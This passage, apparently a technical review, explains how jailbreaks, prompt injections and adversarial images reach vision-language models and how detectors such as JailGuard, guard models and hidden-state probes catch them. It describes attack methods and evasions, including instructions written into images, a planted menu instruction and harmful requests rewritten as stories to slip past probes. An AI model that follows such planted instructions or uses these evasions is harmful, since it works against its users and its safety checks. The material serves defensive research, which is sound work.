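# Detecting malicious inputs to vision-language models and adapting the model's response

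## How vision-language models work and how malicious inputs reach them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. For example, a user can photograph a broken hinge and ask how to fix it. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for making a weapon. Attackers look for inputs that make the model answer such requests anyway, or follow instructions from someone other than the user, and they can put these attacks in the image as well as the text. One family of defences leaves the model's weights unchanged. Instead, a detector scores each input for risk while the model is in use, and the system changes how the model responds when the score is high.

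Leading models differ considerably in how well they resist attacks without such help. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested several of them against multimodal attacks. GPT-5.2 stayed safe in 97.24% of cases, while Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro dropped to about 60% on one benchmark, according to the report's project page.

### From the image to the first output token

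*Attention Misses Visual Risk* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a wooden chair paired with the question "How can I make the item in the image?" *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how LLaVA 1.5, an open model that safety researchers often use, processes such an input.

The system crops the photograph to a square and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. An image encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes what the patch shows. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP's vectors are in the wrong format for a language model, so a small network, the projector, converts each one into a vector the language model can use, called a visual token.

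A token is the unit a language model processes. In text, it is a word or part of a word, and the model looks up its vector in a table. The question about the chair is roughly ten tokens, so the picture takes up far more of the input than the text. The language model receives them as one sequence, with the 576 visual tokens before the text. According to *AuroraEdge-V-2B* (2026), many later models, including the Qwen2.5-VL series, keep this layout, though the number of visual tokens varies.

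The language model itself is a stack of layers. At every layer each token has a vector of its own, the hidden state (also called the activation), and the layer updates it by addition:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $f_i^l$ comes from a feed-forward network that transforms each token's vector separately. In Phi-3.5-vision, one of the models in *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026), each token's hidden state has 3,072 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

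A visual token does not correspond to any word when it leaves the projector. Neo and colleagues found that its hidden state becomes more similar to readable words as it passes through the layers, and that information about an object stays mostly at the object's location in the image. When they replaced an object's tokens and their immediate neighbours with an average token, LLaVA 1.5 dropped the object from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it.

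Attention lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The last token of the input is therefore the only one that can draw on the whole picture and the whole question. After the final layer, the model converts this token's hidden state into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The system uses these probabilities to pick the first output token, which might be "To" (as in "To build a chair…") or "Sorry". It then appends that token to the sequence and repeats the process for the next one.

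The model's judgement about safety also ends up at the last token. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, built pairs of inputs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ in one word or one small image region. They asked three open models whether each combination of image and text was safe, then copied hidden states from the safe run into the unsafe run to see which ones carried the verdict. The states at the changed word or region carried it in early layers, and the states at the text that follows carried it in middle layers. From a point between 54% and 70% of the way through the layers, copying the last token's state alone restored more than 90% of the safe verdict. The experiment used yes-or-no questions about safety rather than ordinary chat, but the result helps explain why most detectors that use the model's internal states read the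 last token.

### Kinds of malicious input

An attacker can alter an image's pixel values too slightly for a person to notice but enough to shift the vectors that the encoder produces. In a harmless example, the model would describe a photograph of a dog as a teapot, though the photograph looks untouched. Keeping a model's weights secret does not rule this out. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks in which the attacker computes the change on a similar open model and applies it to the closed one.

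An attacker can put instructions in an image by writing them there as text, which requires no computation. For example, a user could send a photograph of a whiteboard with "Write a poem about rain" on it and type a message asking the model to do what is on the board. A filter that inspects only typed text will pass this message, whatever is written on the board.

In other cases the image and the text are harmless separately but harmful together. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues pair a picture of a railing at a cliff edge with the questions "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" Both questions are harmless without the picture. A dangerous combination can come from a careless user as well as a malicious one. Models have done poorly on these cases. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,187 image-text pairs and then asked seventeen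 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the same pairs. Accuracy was above 90% when the image or the text alone gave a clear signal, and 20% to 55% when the label depended on both together. In 34% of the errors on these joint cases, the model had classified the image and the text correctly when given each alone.

The last kind is prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material that the model will read. For example, a diner photographs a menu and asks a model for the vegetarian dishes. The restaurant has printed an instruction at the bottom of the menu telling any AI model to recommend the soup, and the model recommends it.

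Injections differ from jailbreaks in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants harmful help that the model was trained to refuse, whereas in the menu case the user is the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) attributes injection to a third party, "not the user nor the AI", and the software developer Willison (2024) had earlier complained that people use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. Usage is still not quite settled. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also counts "direct" injections, where a user types an order into, say, a translation app to override the app's own instructions, and the victim, if there is one, is the app's developer.

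Either attack can arrive as text or as an image, and Azov and colleagues train a single detector that puts both attacks in one malicious class. That is reasonable for raising an alarm, but the two attacks need different responses. The model should refuse the jailbreaker but still give the diner the vegetarian dishes, since a refusal would punish the wrong person. An injected instruction can also be harmless in itself, such as one to recommend soup, so a detector that responds to harmful topics can miss it. The instruction is illegitimate because of its source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training data that teaches models to prioritize instructions from the most trusted source.

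### Why refusal training on text can fail for images

Developers usually build a VLM around a language model that has already learned, from text, to refuse harmful requests. They then have to connect the images. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, describe the usual first step: developers train the projector on captioned images and keep the encoder and the language model frozen. The training minimises

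$$-\log P(\text{caption} \mid \text{projected image})$$

which rewards correct captions and nothing else. Nothing in it requires the visual tokens of a weapon to land near the word "weapon", where the refusal training would take effect.

In LLaVA, Yang and colleagues found that visual tokens were more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens were from each other. Across a handful of open models, those with a wider gap tended to give a higher share of unsafe answers (a correlation of 0.71). So few models would be weak evidence on their own, but when the group added a penalty on the distance during projector training, unsafe answers fell by up to 16.3%. Studies of deeper layers also found a mismatch between images and text. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared images with text of the same meaning and found that their hidden states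 matched poorly at the layers where the safety mechanism activates. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that adding an image moves hidden states away from the text-only range for which developers had optimised the language model.

Teaching a VLM to follow instructions about images can make it forget some of its earlier safety training, as happened in experiments on three VLMs that Chen and colleagues cite.

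In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested the gap more directly. They gave LLaVA-CoT, a VLM that reasons step by step, the same harmful instructions either typed or drawn in an image, with and without a warning that the request was harmful and that the model should refuse. The warning cut the share of successful attacks from 55.6% to zero for typed instructions, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% for drawn ones. The comparison is imperfect because the typed condition had no image and so ran without the model's multimodal reasoning mode.

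When a vision-language model classifies an unsafe image as safe, it can usually still identify the hazard. In tests by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, three models made this error 78 times, and in 61 of those cases they correctly answered a question about the hazard, such as "Is the traffic light red?" The failure occurred in passing information from the image to the text after it. When the question was about safety, the hidden states of that text moved only 9% to 20% as far towards "unsafe" as in the cases the models got right. When the question was about what the picture showed, the corresponding shift was 75% to 85%. Park and colleagues likewise attribute the problem to weak attention to the dangerous part of the image.

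Images do not always weaken refusal. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to requests that never mention one and tested 22 configurations of open models. The blank image clearly changed the readiness to refuse in 17 of them, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. Qwen3-VL-2B went from refusing 40.0% of harmless but risky-sounding requests to refusing 74.1%, while one version of LLaVA-1.5 went from refusing 61.8% of harmful requests to refusing 29.3%. Because a blank image contains no hazard for the model to miss, misplaced visual tokens cannot fully explain these changes. Refusal rates from text-only tests are a poor guide to how often the same model refuses with an image attached, and can be too high or too low.

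### Measuring detectors and attacks

Suppose a detector gives a risk score to each of 100 malicious and 100 benign inputs, and the system flags every input whose score is above a threshold. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious inputs | 90 | 10 | TPR = 90/100 = 90% |
| 100 benign inputs | 5 | 95 | FPR = 5/100 = 5% |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious inputs that the system flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. A lower threshold tends to raise both, so where to set it depends on whether missing a malicious input is worse than flagging a benign one.

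AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random malicious input scores higher than a random benign one, so it doesn't depend on any one threshold. The table's inputs form 100 × 100 = 10,000 malicious-benign pairs. If the malicious input scores higher in 9,700 of them, the AUROC is 0.97. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Two detectors with the same AUROC can still perform very differently at the low FPR an operator may require.

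The attack success rate (ASR) is about the model's answers and not the detector's alarms. It is the share of attacks after which the model gives the harmful answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,J(y_i) = \text{harmful}\,]$$

where $y_i$ is the answer to attack $i$ and $J$ is a judge, usually another language model. Say that the system refuses all 90 flagged attacks and that the model, unaided, refuses 4 of the 10 that the detector missed. Six attacks succeed, and the ASR is 6%. That figure is hard to interpret without the ASR of the undefended model, because some of the credit may belong to the model's own training. Judges vary too. Yang and colleagues used one called Beaver-dam-7B and Park and colleagues used MD-Judge, so rates from different papers are only roughly comparable.

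### Detection and steering

Now let the user send the question about the chair again, word for word, with a photograph of a weapon. The right response changes from carpentry advice to a refusal. A filter on the text cannot separate the two requests, because the text is identical, and a filter that blocks every picture of a weapon would also block a museum visitor who asks how old a musket is. The detector has to take image and question together and produce a risk score that is low for the chair and high for the weapon. Steering then acts on the hidden states while the model answers:

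$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a steering vector, for instance a direction that makes refusal more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. In gated steering, $\alpha$ is zero unless the risk score passes a threshold. In scaled steering, $\alpha$ rises continuously with the estimated risk, so there is almost no steering for the chair and strong steering for the weapon.

The push should be conditional because unconditional caution affects benign requests as well as harmful ones. When Park and colleagues added a written safety instruction to the question, LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers moved towards refusal for both safe and dangerous objects. Retraining can have a similar effect. Yousaf and colleagues found that one safety-training method cut LLaVA-CoT's attack success rate from 58.1% to 2.8% but raised over-refusal, the refusal of benign requests, from 30.7% to 71.7%. The benign requests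 in that test were pseudo-malicious inputs, which are harmless but have harmful-looking wording or imagery, such as a picture of a basketball game with the message "Shoot!!"

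## Choosing what the detector inspects

A detector can look for an attack in the request, the model's internal computation or the model's draft answer. The choice depends largely on practical constraints. A company that reaches a model through another firm's API gets only text back, so it cannot use a detector that needs hidden states. A detector that waits for a complete answer delays every user. Some attacks also leave no trace in some of these places, so even a good detector would miss them there.

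### Answers to altered copies

Attackers often have to tune an input finely to get it past a model's safety training. A small change therefore tends to break the attack, while it usually changes the answer to an ordinary request very little. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to detect attacks.

The system makes several altered copies of the input. For an image, it might rotate, blur or crop the picture, mask part of it or shift its colours. The model answers every copy. The system turns each answer into a vector and measures the similarity of every pair of answers, which is close to 1 when two answers mean nearly the same. For each answer $i$ it then rescales the similarities to sum to 1, which gives a profile $Q_i$ of how that answer relates to all $N$ of them. Finally it compares the profiles using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how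 far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

If any $D_{ij}$ reaches a threshold, the system flags the input.

In an example with three copies and invented similarities, two answers are almost identical (0.95), and the third is a refusal with a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. The first answer's profile is about (0.44, 0.42, 0.13) and the refusal's is about (0.19, 0.19, 0.63). The divergence between them is 0.52, far above the threshold of 0.025 that Zhang and colleagues set for images on MiniGPT-4, an open VLM. The two similar answers diverge by only 0.001. If the model refuses every copy, the answers agree and the divergence is tiny, so a separate rule flags the input.

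JailGuard needs only the ability to send requests to the model. It classified 82.90% of image inputs correctly on a test set whose attacks had all already succeeded against the target model. Using four copies instead of eight did not lower accuracy much. These figures are weak for a filter on all traffic, though. Accuracy on benign text samples was just "over 80%", so nearly one in five ordinary text requests could trigger a false alarm.

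The method should have most trouble with attacks that don't have to be finely tuned. A photograph of a weapon with the question "How can I make the item in the image?" means the same thing after a slight blur, so a model that answers it once will probably answer every copy. The method can also mistake benign requests for attacks. If a mask covers a vegetarian dish on the diner's menu, the model's lists of vegetarian dishes will differ. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the settings are specific to each model and may not work on unseen attacks.

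### The image against a caption or a cleaned copy

MirrorCheck and CIDER, both from 2024, look for pixel changes too slight for a person to notice. In MirrorCheck, the protected model captions the image, a text-to-image generator draws a picture from the caption, and an image encoder compares the two pictures. If an attacker has altered a photograph of a dog so that the model describes a teapot, the generator draws a teapot and the mismatch reveals the change.

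CIDER compares the image with the text of the request, without using a caption. It measures their similarity before and after a denoising model cleans the image. A large change suggests that the pixel noise carried meaning.

Neither method needs access to the protected model's internals. MirrorCheck adds one call to the protected model and a run of the image generator, which is also a large model. CIDER runs only the denoiser and an encoder, with no extra calls to the protected model.

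MirrorCheck and CIDER have little to detect when the attack is plainly visible in the image. If the image shows an instruction on a whiteboard, the model can caption it accurately, and cleaning the image leaves the words legible. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with its own hidden-state detector on LLaVA. MirrorCheck and CIDER had AUROCs of 0.860 and 0.850 on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful image-text requests, but only 0.725 and 0.713 on a set of images with the harmful request written in them. JailGuard's scores were almost the same as MirrorCheck's on both datasets. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, so these numbers may be somewhat low.

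### Separate guard models

A guard model classifies content for another model. LlavaGuard, from 2024, is a family of VLMs that take an image and a written safety policy and return a rating, a category and a short reason. It classifies the image without the user's question, so a photograph of a musket gets the same result whether the user wants to know its age or how to build one. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025, classifies the text and images of a request together and can also classify the guarded model's response.

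A guard needs no access to the protected model and adds one call to a usually smaller model. The operator can run the guard while the protected model starts its answer, and hold the answer back until the verdict is ready. One guard can also serve several protected models, and its policy is easier to inspect than a set of learned weights.

Prompting a cheap general-purpose model to act as the guard seems to be a poor substitute for training one. Azov and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite this way on images containing jailbreaks or injections. It reached an F1 of 0.54, against 0.99 for their own hidden-state detector on Phi-3.5-vision. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The comparison was uneven, since their detector had about 65,000 labelled examples and a threshold tuned for Phi-3.5-vision, while Gemini had only a prompt.

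Guards are likely to struggle when the image and text are harmful only in combination, since even the leading models Palaskar and colleagues tested did poorly on those cases. Guards that look for harmful topics also tend to miss prompt injections, a criticism Zhang and colleagues make of Microsoft's Azure content detector.

### The drafted answer

Checking the model's draft answer is appealing because any harm would come from the answer. If the model has already refused, the detector doesn't need to block anything.

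ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On") is a 2024 method that uses the protected model to judge its own answers. The model drafts an answer and is then asked whether that answer is harmful. If it replies yes, the system has it describe the image in words, removes the image and has it answer again from the description, so that its refusal training on text can take effect. This adds one model call to an ordinary request and three to a flagged one.

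ETA, also from 2024, uses two outside checks. Before generation, CLIP measures how closely the image matches a description of unsafe content. After generation, a reward model, a network trained to rate answers, scores the draft for safety. The system starts a new answer only if the image and the draft both fail their checks. It begins that answer with a cautious phrase, samples several candidates for each sentence and keeps the best. An ordinary request therefore needs no extra call to the protected model, though it does need CLIP and the reward model.

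Either way, the user waits for the full draft. If ECSO flags a harmless request, the user gets an answer based on a description of the image, which may lack the detail they asked about. And a draft that recommends the soup will pass any check for harmful content.

A draft can also look harmless when read alone because its meaning depends on the question. Anthropic had this problem with its first Constitutional Classifiers, guard models that screened prompts and responses separately for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the response together with the prompt. Paid attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate, although the two systems guarded different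 Claude models. The new classifier needed about 50% more compute.

### Gradients and hidden states

GradSafe, a 2024 method designed for text models, pairs the input $x$ with the answer "Sure" and computes how the model's weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. In a model with refusal training, these gradients look alike for different harmful requests, at least in certain parts of the network. The score is the similarity between the new gradient and an average $g_{\text{ref}}$ from a few known harmful prompts:

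$$\text{score}(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta[-\log P(\text{"Sure"}\mid x)],\; g_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

GradSafe did best of the seven rival methods that Jiang and colleagues tested on LLaVA, with an average AUROC of 0.798. It needs the model's weights and a backward pass, which takes about twice the computation of the forward pass and a lot of memory. Software for serving models to users is not normally set up for backward passes. The gradient that GradSafe detects comes from the model's refusal training, so an image that doesn't trigger the trained refusal behavior may not produce that gradient either.

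Hidden-state detectors use vectors that the model already computes. A small classifier, called a probe, turns these vectors into a risk score before the first output token. One such detector, HiddenDetect, measures how closely the vectors match refusal words. The operator needs access to the activations, which in practice means hosting the model. With a closed model, the operator can take vectors from a separate image-and-text encoder, as JailDAM does, or run an additional, open VLM only for its hidden states.

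A probe works with only one model and can fail badly on inputs unlike its training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One standard design missed 10% of these requests in short prompts and 88% in very long ones. Training it on long prompts as well cut the miss rate on very long prompts to about 1%, but took 22 times as much compute. Other designs, which use the highest score from any part of the prompt, missed 3% to 5% without training on long prompts.

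### The compute for one request

Suppose a VLM has 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A request contains 576 visual tokens and 24 text tokens, and the answer is 200 tokens long. A common approximation, which Cunningham and colleagues also use, is two operations per parameter for every token. Leaving out the image encoder, an ordinary answer takes

$$(600 + 200) \times 14\ \text{billion} = 11.2\ \text{trillion operations.}$$

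A detector that samples answers to eight altered copies adds 89.6 trillion operations, so the request takes nine times as much computation as before. With four copies, it takes five times as much.

A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden states, can read the last input token at every layer for

$$2 \times 32 \times 4096 \approx 262{,}000\ \text{operations,}$$

or about one part in 43 million of the ordinary answer. This holds only if the operator was going to run the forward pass anyway. An operator who runs a second 7-billion-parameter VLM just to get hidden states pays for its pass over the 600 input tokens, which is 8.4 trillion operations, or 75% of the cost of an answer.

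The difference in waiting time is also large. If the model takes 0.1 seconds to process the input and 0.02 seconds to generate each output token, the first word appears after about 0.1 seconds without a detector. With enough hardware, the system can answer all eight copies at once, but it must finish the answers before comparing them, so the first word appears after about 4.1 seconds. A probe's score is ready once the model has processed the input, before it starts answering.

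*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay that a probe adds to Beam, a text model from Reflection AI. The probe scores every token, and the system releases each output token only after its score arrives. With 64 simultaneous users, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second. Moving the probe to its own GPU reduced that loss to 0.6% but required a fifth GPU. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters, so most of the overhead came from scheduling and waiting.

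### What developers run in production

Anthropic's published systems now need much less additional computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations. Later that year, Anthropic found that linear probes could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model, with almost no extra computation, and that they worked well as the first stage of a two-stage system.

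Cunningham and colleagues describe the system that followed. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is answering. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because a flag only triggers a further check. In a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the classifiers scored real traffic without affecting the answers, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for that check and the full system flagged 0.05%. The system used 3.5% as much compute as the first-generation classifiers used for comparison. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability.

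Combining a probe with a small, separate guard classifier caught more recorded jailbreak attempts than combining two separate classifiers, while using less compute. The probe combination caught more because the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

Google DeepMind's probes inspect only the input. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. Their two-stage system uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to a larger model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a slightly lower error than sending all of them, at around one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Attackers can still evade detection by adapting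 their prompts. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the main probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

OpenAI has used first checks that take little compute for different purposes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, in 2025 it screened for biology and other high-risk topics with a fast classifier and sent matching conversations to a slower one. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain of checks on the company's internal traffic, in which activation probes are followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and eventually people. That system is meant to detect misconduct by the models, not malicious users.

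A probe can sometimes work well without the support of a larger model. At a setting that flagged about 5% of benign agent sessions, the probe of Alfano and colleagues caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large open model that they prompted to act as a monitor. The probe benefited from training data that resembled the test. On short, isolated requests about cyberattacks, Kimi K3 and two other prompted models did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

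The evidence from production is almost entirely about text. Cunningham and colleagues report no results for images. Kramár and colleagues tested on written prompts, conversations and code, and Alfano and colleagues on the text and tool calls of software agents. Probes can in principle cover images too, because visual tokens pass through the same layers as words. But for a probe trained only on text, images would be a kind of input absent from its training, much as very long prompts were for earlier probes. An operator who wants to cover images should train and test the probe on them.

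### Choosing by access, latency and threat

For an operator who hosts the model, the sensible starting point is a probe on every request with an image-capable guard behind it. An operator without access to activations will probably do best with a guard, plus a check of the draft if users can tolerate the wait. The slower methods make sense mainly for narrow jobs, such as screening uploaded images for hidden pixel changes when nobody is waiting for an answer.

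| What the detector inspects | Access needed | Extra work per request | Wait before the first word | Best suited to | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to altered copies (JailGuard) | Requests only | 4 to 8 full answers | A full answer | Finely tuned jailbreaks and injections | Plainly worded harmful requests |
| Image against a caption (MirrorCheck) | Requests only | One caption and one generated picture | Captioning and drawing | Invisible pixel changes | Text in the image, harmful combinations |
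| Image against a cleaned copy (CIDER) | None | Denoising and encoding | Denoising | Invisible pixel changes | Text in the image, harmful combinations |
| Image and text, by a guard model | None | One call to a second model | Short if the guard is small | Harmful topics | Harmful combinations, harmless-looking injections |
| Drafted answer (ECSO, ETA) | Requests only for the check | One self-check (ECSO) or two scoring models (ETA), more if flagged | A full answer | Harmful answers from any kind of input | Disguised answers, injections with harmless results |
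| Gradients (GradSafe) | Weights | One backward pass | About two more passes over the input | Jailbreaks that refusal training covers | Images that fail to trigger that training |
| Hidden states | Activations | Almost none | About 0.1 seconds for Beam | Attacks like those in the training data | Unfamiliar kinds of input |
| Hidden states, then a guard | Activations | A guard call for roughly 5% to 10% of requests | As for hidden states, longer for doubtful cases | High traffic with few attacks | Attacks that get a low score from the probe |

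## Scoring an input from the model's hidden states

If a model is about to treat a request as harmful, the hidden state of the last input token should already differ from the state for a harmless request. In text models, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with up to 99% accuracy by applying small probes to intermediate layers (*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*). *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports consistent differences between the hidden states of jailbreaks and benign prompts across eight language models.

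VLMs show similar differences. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. A linear classifier could tell the three groups apart almost perfectly from the hidden states in the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5.

Attacks that differ from the training examples are much harder to recognise. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, trained a classifier on each layer of Janus-Pro, an open VLM. Nearly every classifier was close to 100% accurate on data like the training data, but every one fell below 80% on at least one of six test sets. A classifier that can use thousands of numbers will often rely on differences unrelated to harm, such as whether the input includes an image.

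HiddenDetect limits the detector to a list of words, NEARSIDE to a single direction, and JailNeurons to a small set of neurons. Other designs use the whole state but score it differently. SALLIE, the detector from Azov and colleagues, compares an input with its nearest labelled examples. RCS (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*) contrasts benign and malicious states.

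### HiddenDetect: similarity to refusal words

HiddenDetect requires no training. At each layer, it measures how strongly the model's hidden state points towards words that go with refusals.

To build the word list, Jiang and colleagues first gave the model harmful image-text requests and collected the words that appeared most often in its refusals, such as "sorry". They then looked for more words in the model's hidden states. A model normally converts only its final hidden state into a score for every vocabulary entry, but the same conversion also works on earlier layers. The group applied it to the last input token at every layer and added any of the five highest-scoring entries that related to refusal. They repeated this until they found almost no new words.

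The published list has 20 entries. Some are apologetic, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but about half refer to dangers or crimes, such as "deadly" and "illegal". The score therefore measures partly whether the model is about to refuse and partly whether it has detected something dangerous.

The refusal vector $r$ has one position for each vocabulary entry, with a 1 for entries on the list and a 0 for all others. For a new input, the detector converts the last token's state at layer $l$ into vocabulary scores $h_l$ and takes the cosine similarity:

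$$F_l = \frac{h_l \cdot r}{\|h_l\|\,\|r\|} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} h_{l,i}}{\sqrt{|R|}\;\|h_l\|}$$

Here $R$ is the set of listed words. The second form follows because $r$ contains only ones and zeros. $F_l$ is high when the listed words have high scores compared with the vocabulary as a whole.

To find the more useful layers, Jiang and colleagues ran six unsafe and six safe examples through the model and, at each layer, subtracted the average $F_l$ of the safe examples from that of the unsafe ones. They kept the range from the first to the last layer where this gap was larger than in the final layer. For example, if a model had eight layers with gaps of 0.00, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, the detector would use layers 3 to 7, where the gap exceeds the final 0.02. In the 32-layer LLaVA-1.6, the procedure selected layers 16 to 29.

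The risk score is the area under the curve of $F_l$ across the selected layers. The detector approximates it with the trapezoidal rule, which averages each pair of neighbouring values and adds up the averages. If a new input scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.03 at the five layers, the result is

$$\frac{0.02+0.05}{2}+\frac{0.05+0.08}{2}+\frac{0.08+0.07}{2}+\frac{0.07+0.03}{2} = 0.225.$$

A harmless request with values of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 would score 0.06. A threshold of 0.1 would separate the two.

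The choice of layers strongly affects detection. On images with harmful requests written in them, the AUROC was 0.83 with the selected layers, 0.64 with all layers, and 0.50 (chance) with only the layers that the procedure had rejected. In another test, multiplying the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.1 raised the number of harmless but risky-sounding requests that LLaVA refused from 33 to 47, which suggests that these layers help to produce refusals.

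Jiang and colleagues tested the detector on three open VLMs and four datasets:

| Model | XSTest (text) | FigTxt (text) | MM-SafetyBench (images) | FigImg (images) | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 |

XSTest mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them. FigTxt contains harmful requests as typed text, and FigImg contains the same kind of request written in an image. The benign examples for both image datasets come from MM-Vet, a collection of ordinary questions about pictures.

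The near-perfect scores on MM-SafetyBench probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. MM-Vet questions look very little like attacks, and some of the six unsafe examples used to choose the layers have the same format as the test attacks. XSTest is harder because its harmless prompts contain alarming words, and the detector scores clearly lower on it. Other teams have also measured much lower detection rates for HiddenDetect. The weaker results on Qwen-VL may reflect differences in safety training, since the detector can only measure the model's existing tendency to refuse.

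### A later and weaker signal when the harm is in the image

Jiang and colleagues also used $F_l$ to study when the tendency to refuse appears. They compared direct harmful requests with indirect versions of the same requests, with and without a generated image.

Direct requests, even with a matching image attached, produced a stronger refusal signal at every layer than indirect requests did. The signal for indirect requests also peaked later, and it peaked latest when the request included a generated image. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak was late. Four kinds of request are too few to establish a general relationship, but the pattern fits how these models work.

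When a user asks "How can I make the item in the image?" with a photograph of a weapon, the words are harmless, so the model has no basis for refusing until information from the visual tokens has reached the text. This takes several layers, leaving fewer in which a refusal can develop. The experiments of Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues are consistent with this. They suggest that in a 32-layer model, the last token would take over the safety verdict at roughly layers 17 to 22, which is within the range that HiddenDetect selected for LLaVA.

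Developers should therefore choose a detector's layers using examples with images, because layers chosen using typed requests alone could be too early to detect harm shown in a picture. The final layer is also a poor choice, because the gap between unsafe and safe inputs shrinks towards the end of the network. In LLaVA's final layer, many malicious requests scored lower than benign ones.

### NEARSIDE: one direction for altered images

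NEARSIDE detects images whose pixels an attacker has changed to make the model produce harmful output. *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the method and RADAR, a dataset of 4,000 samples for detecting such images. Each sample pairs an ordinary photograph with an altered copy, and both come with the same text. Half of the altered copies target LLaVA and half target MiniGPT-4.

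The group kept a pair only if the model answered harmlessly with the clean photograph and harmfully with the altered one. Two judges, a specialised classifier and GPT-4o mini, had to agree on both answers. This filter matters because many altered images don't produce a harmful answer, and some clean ones do. For each model, RADAR has a training set and three test sets of 500 pairs each.

The detector takes the last input token's state from the final layer. For each training pair, it subtracts the clean state from the altered one, and it averages the differences to get the "attacking direction":

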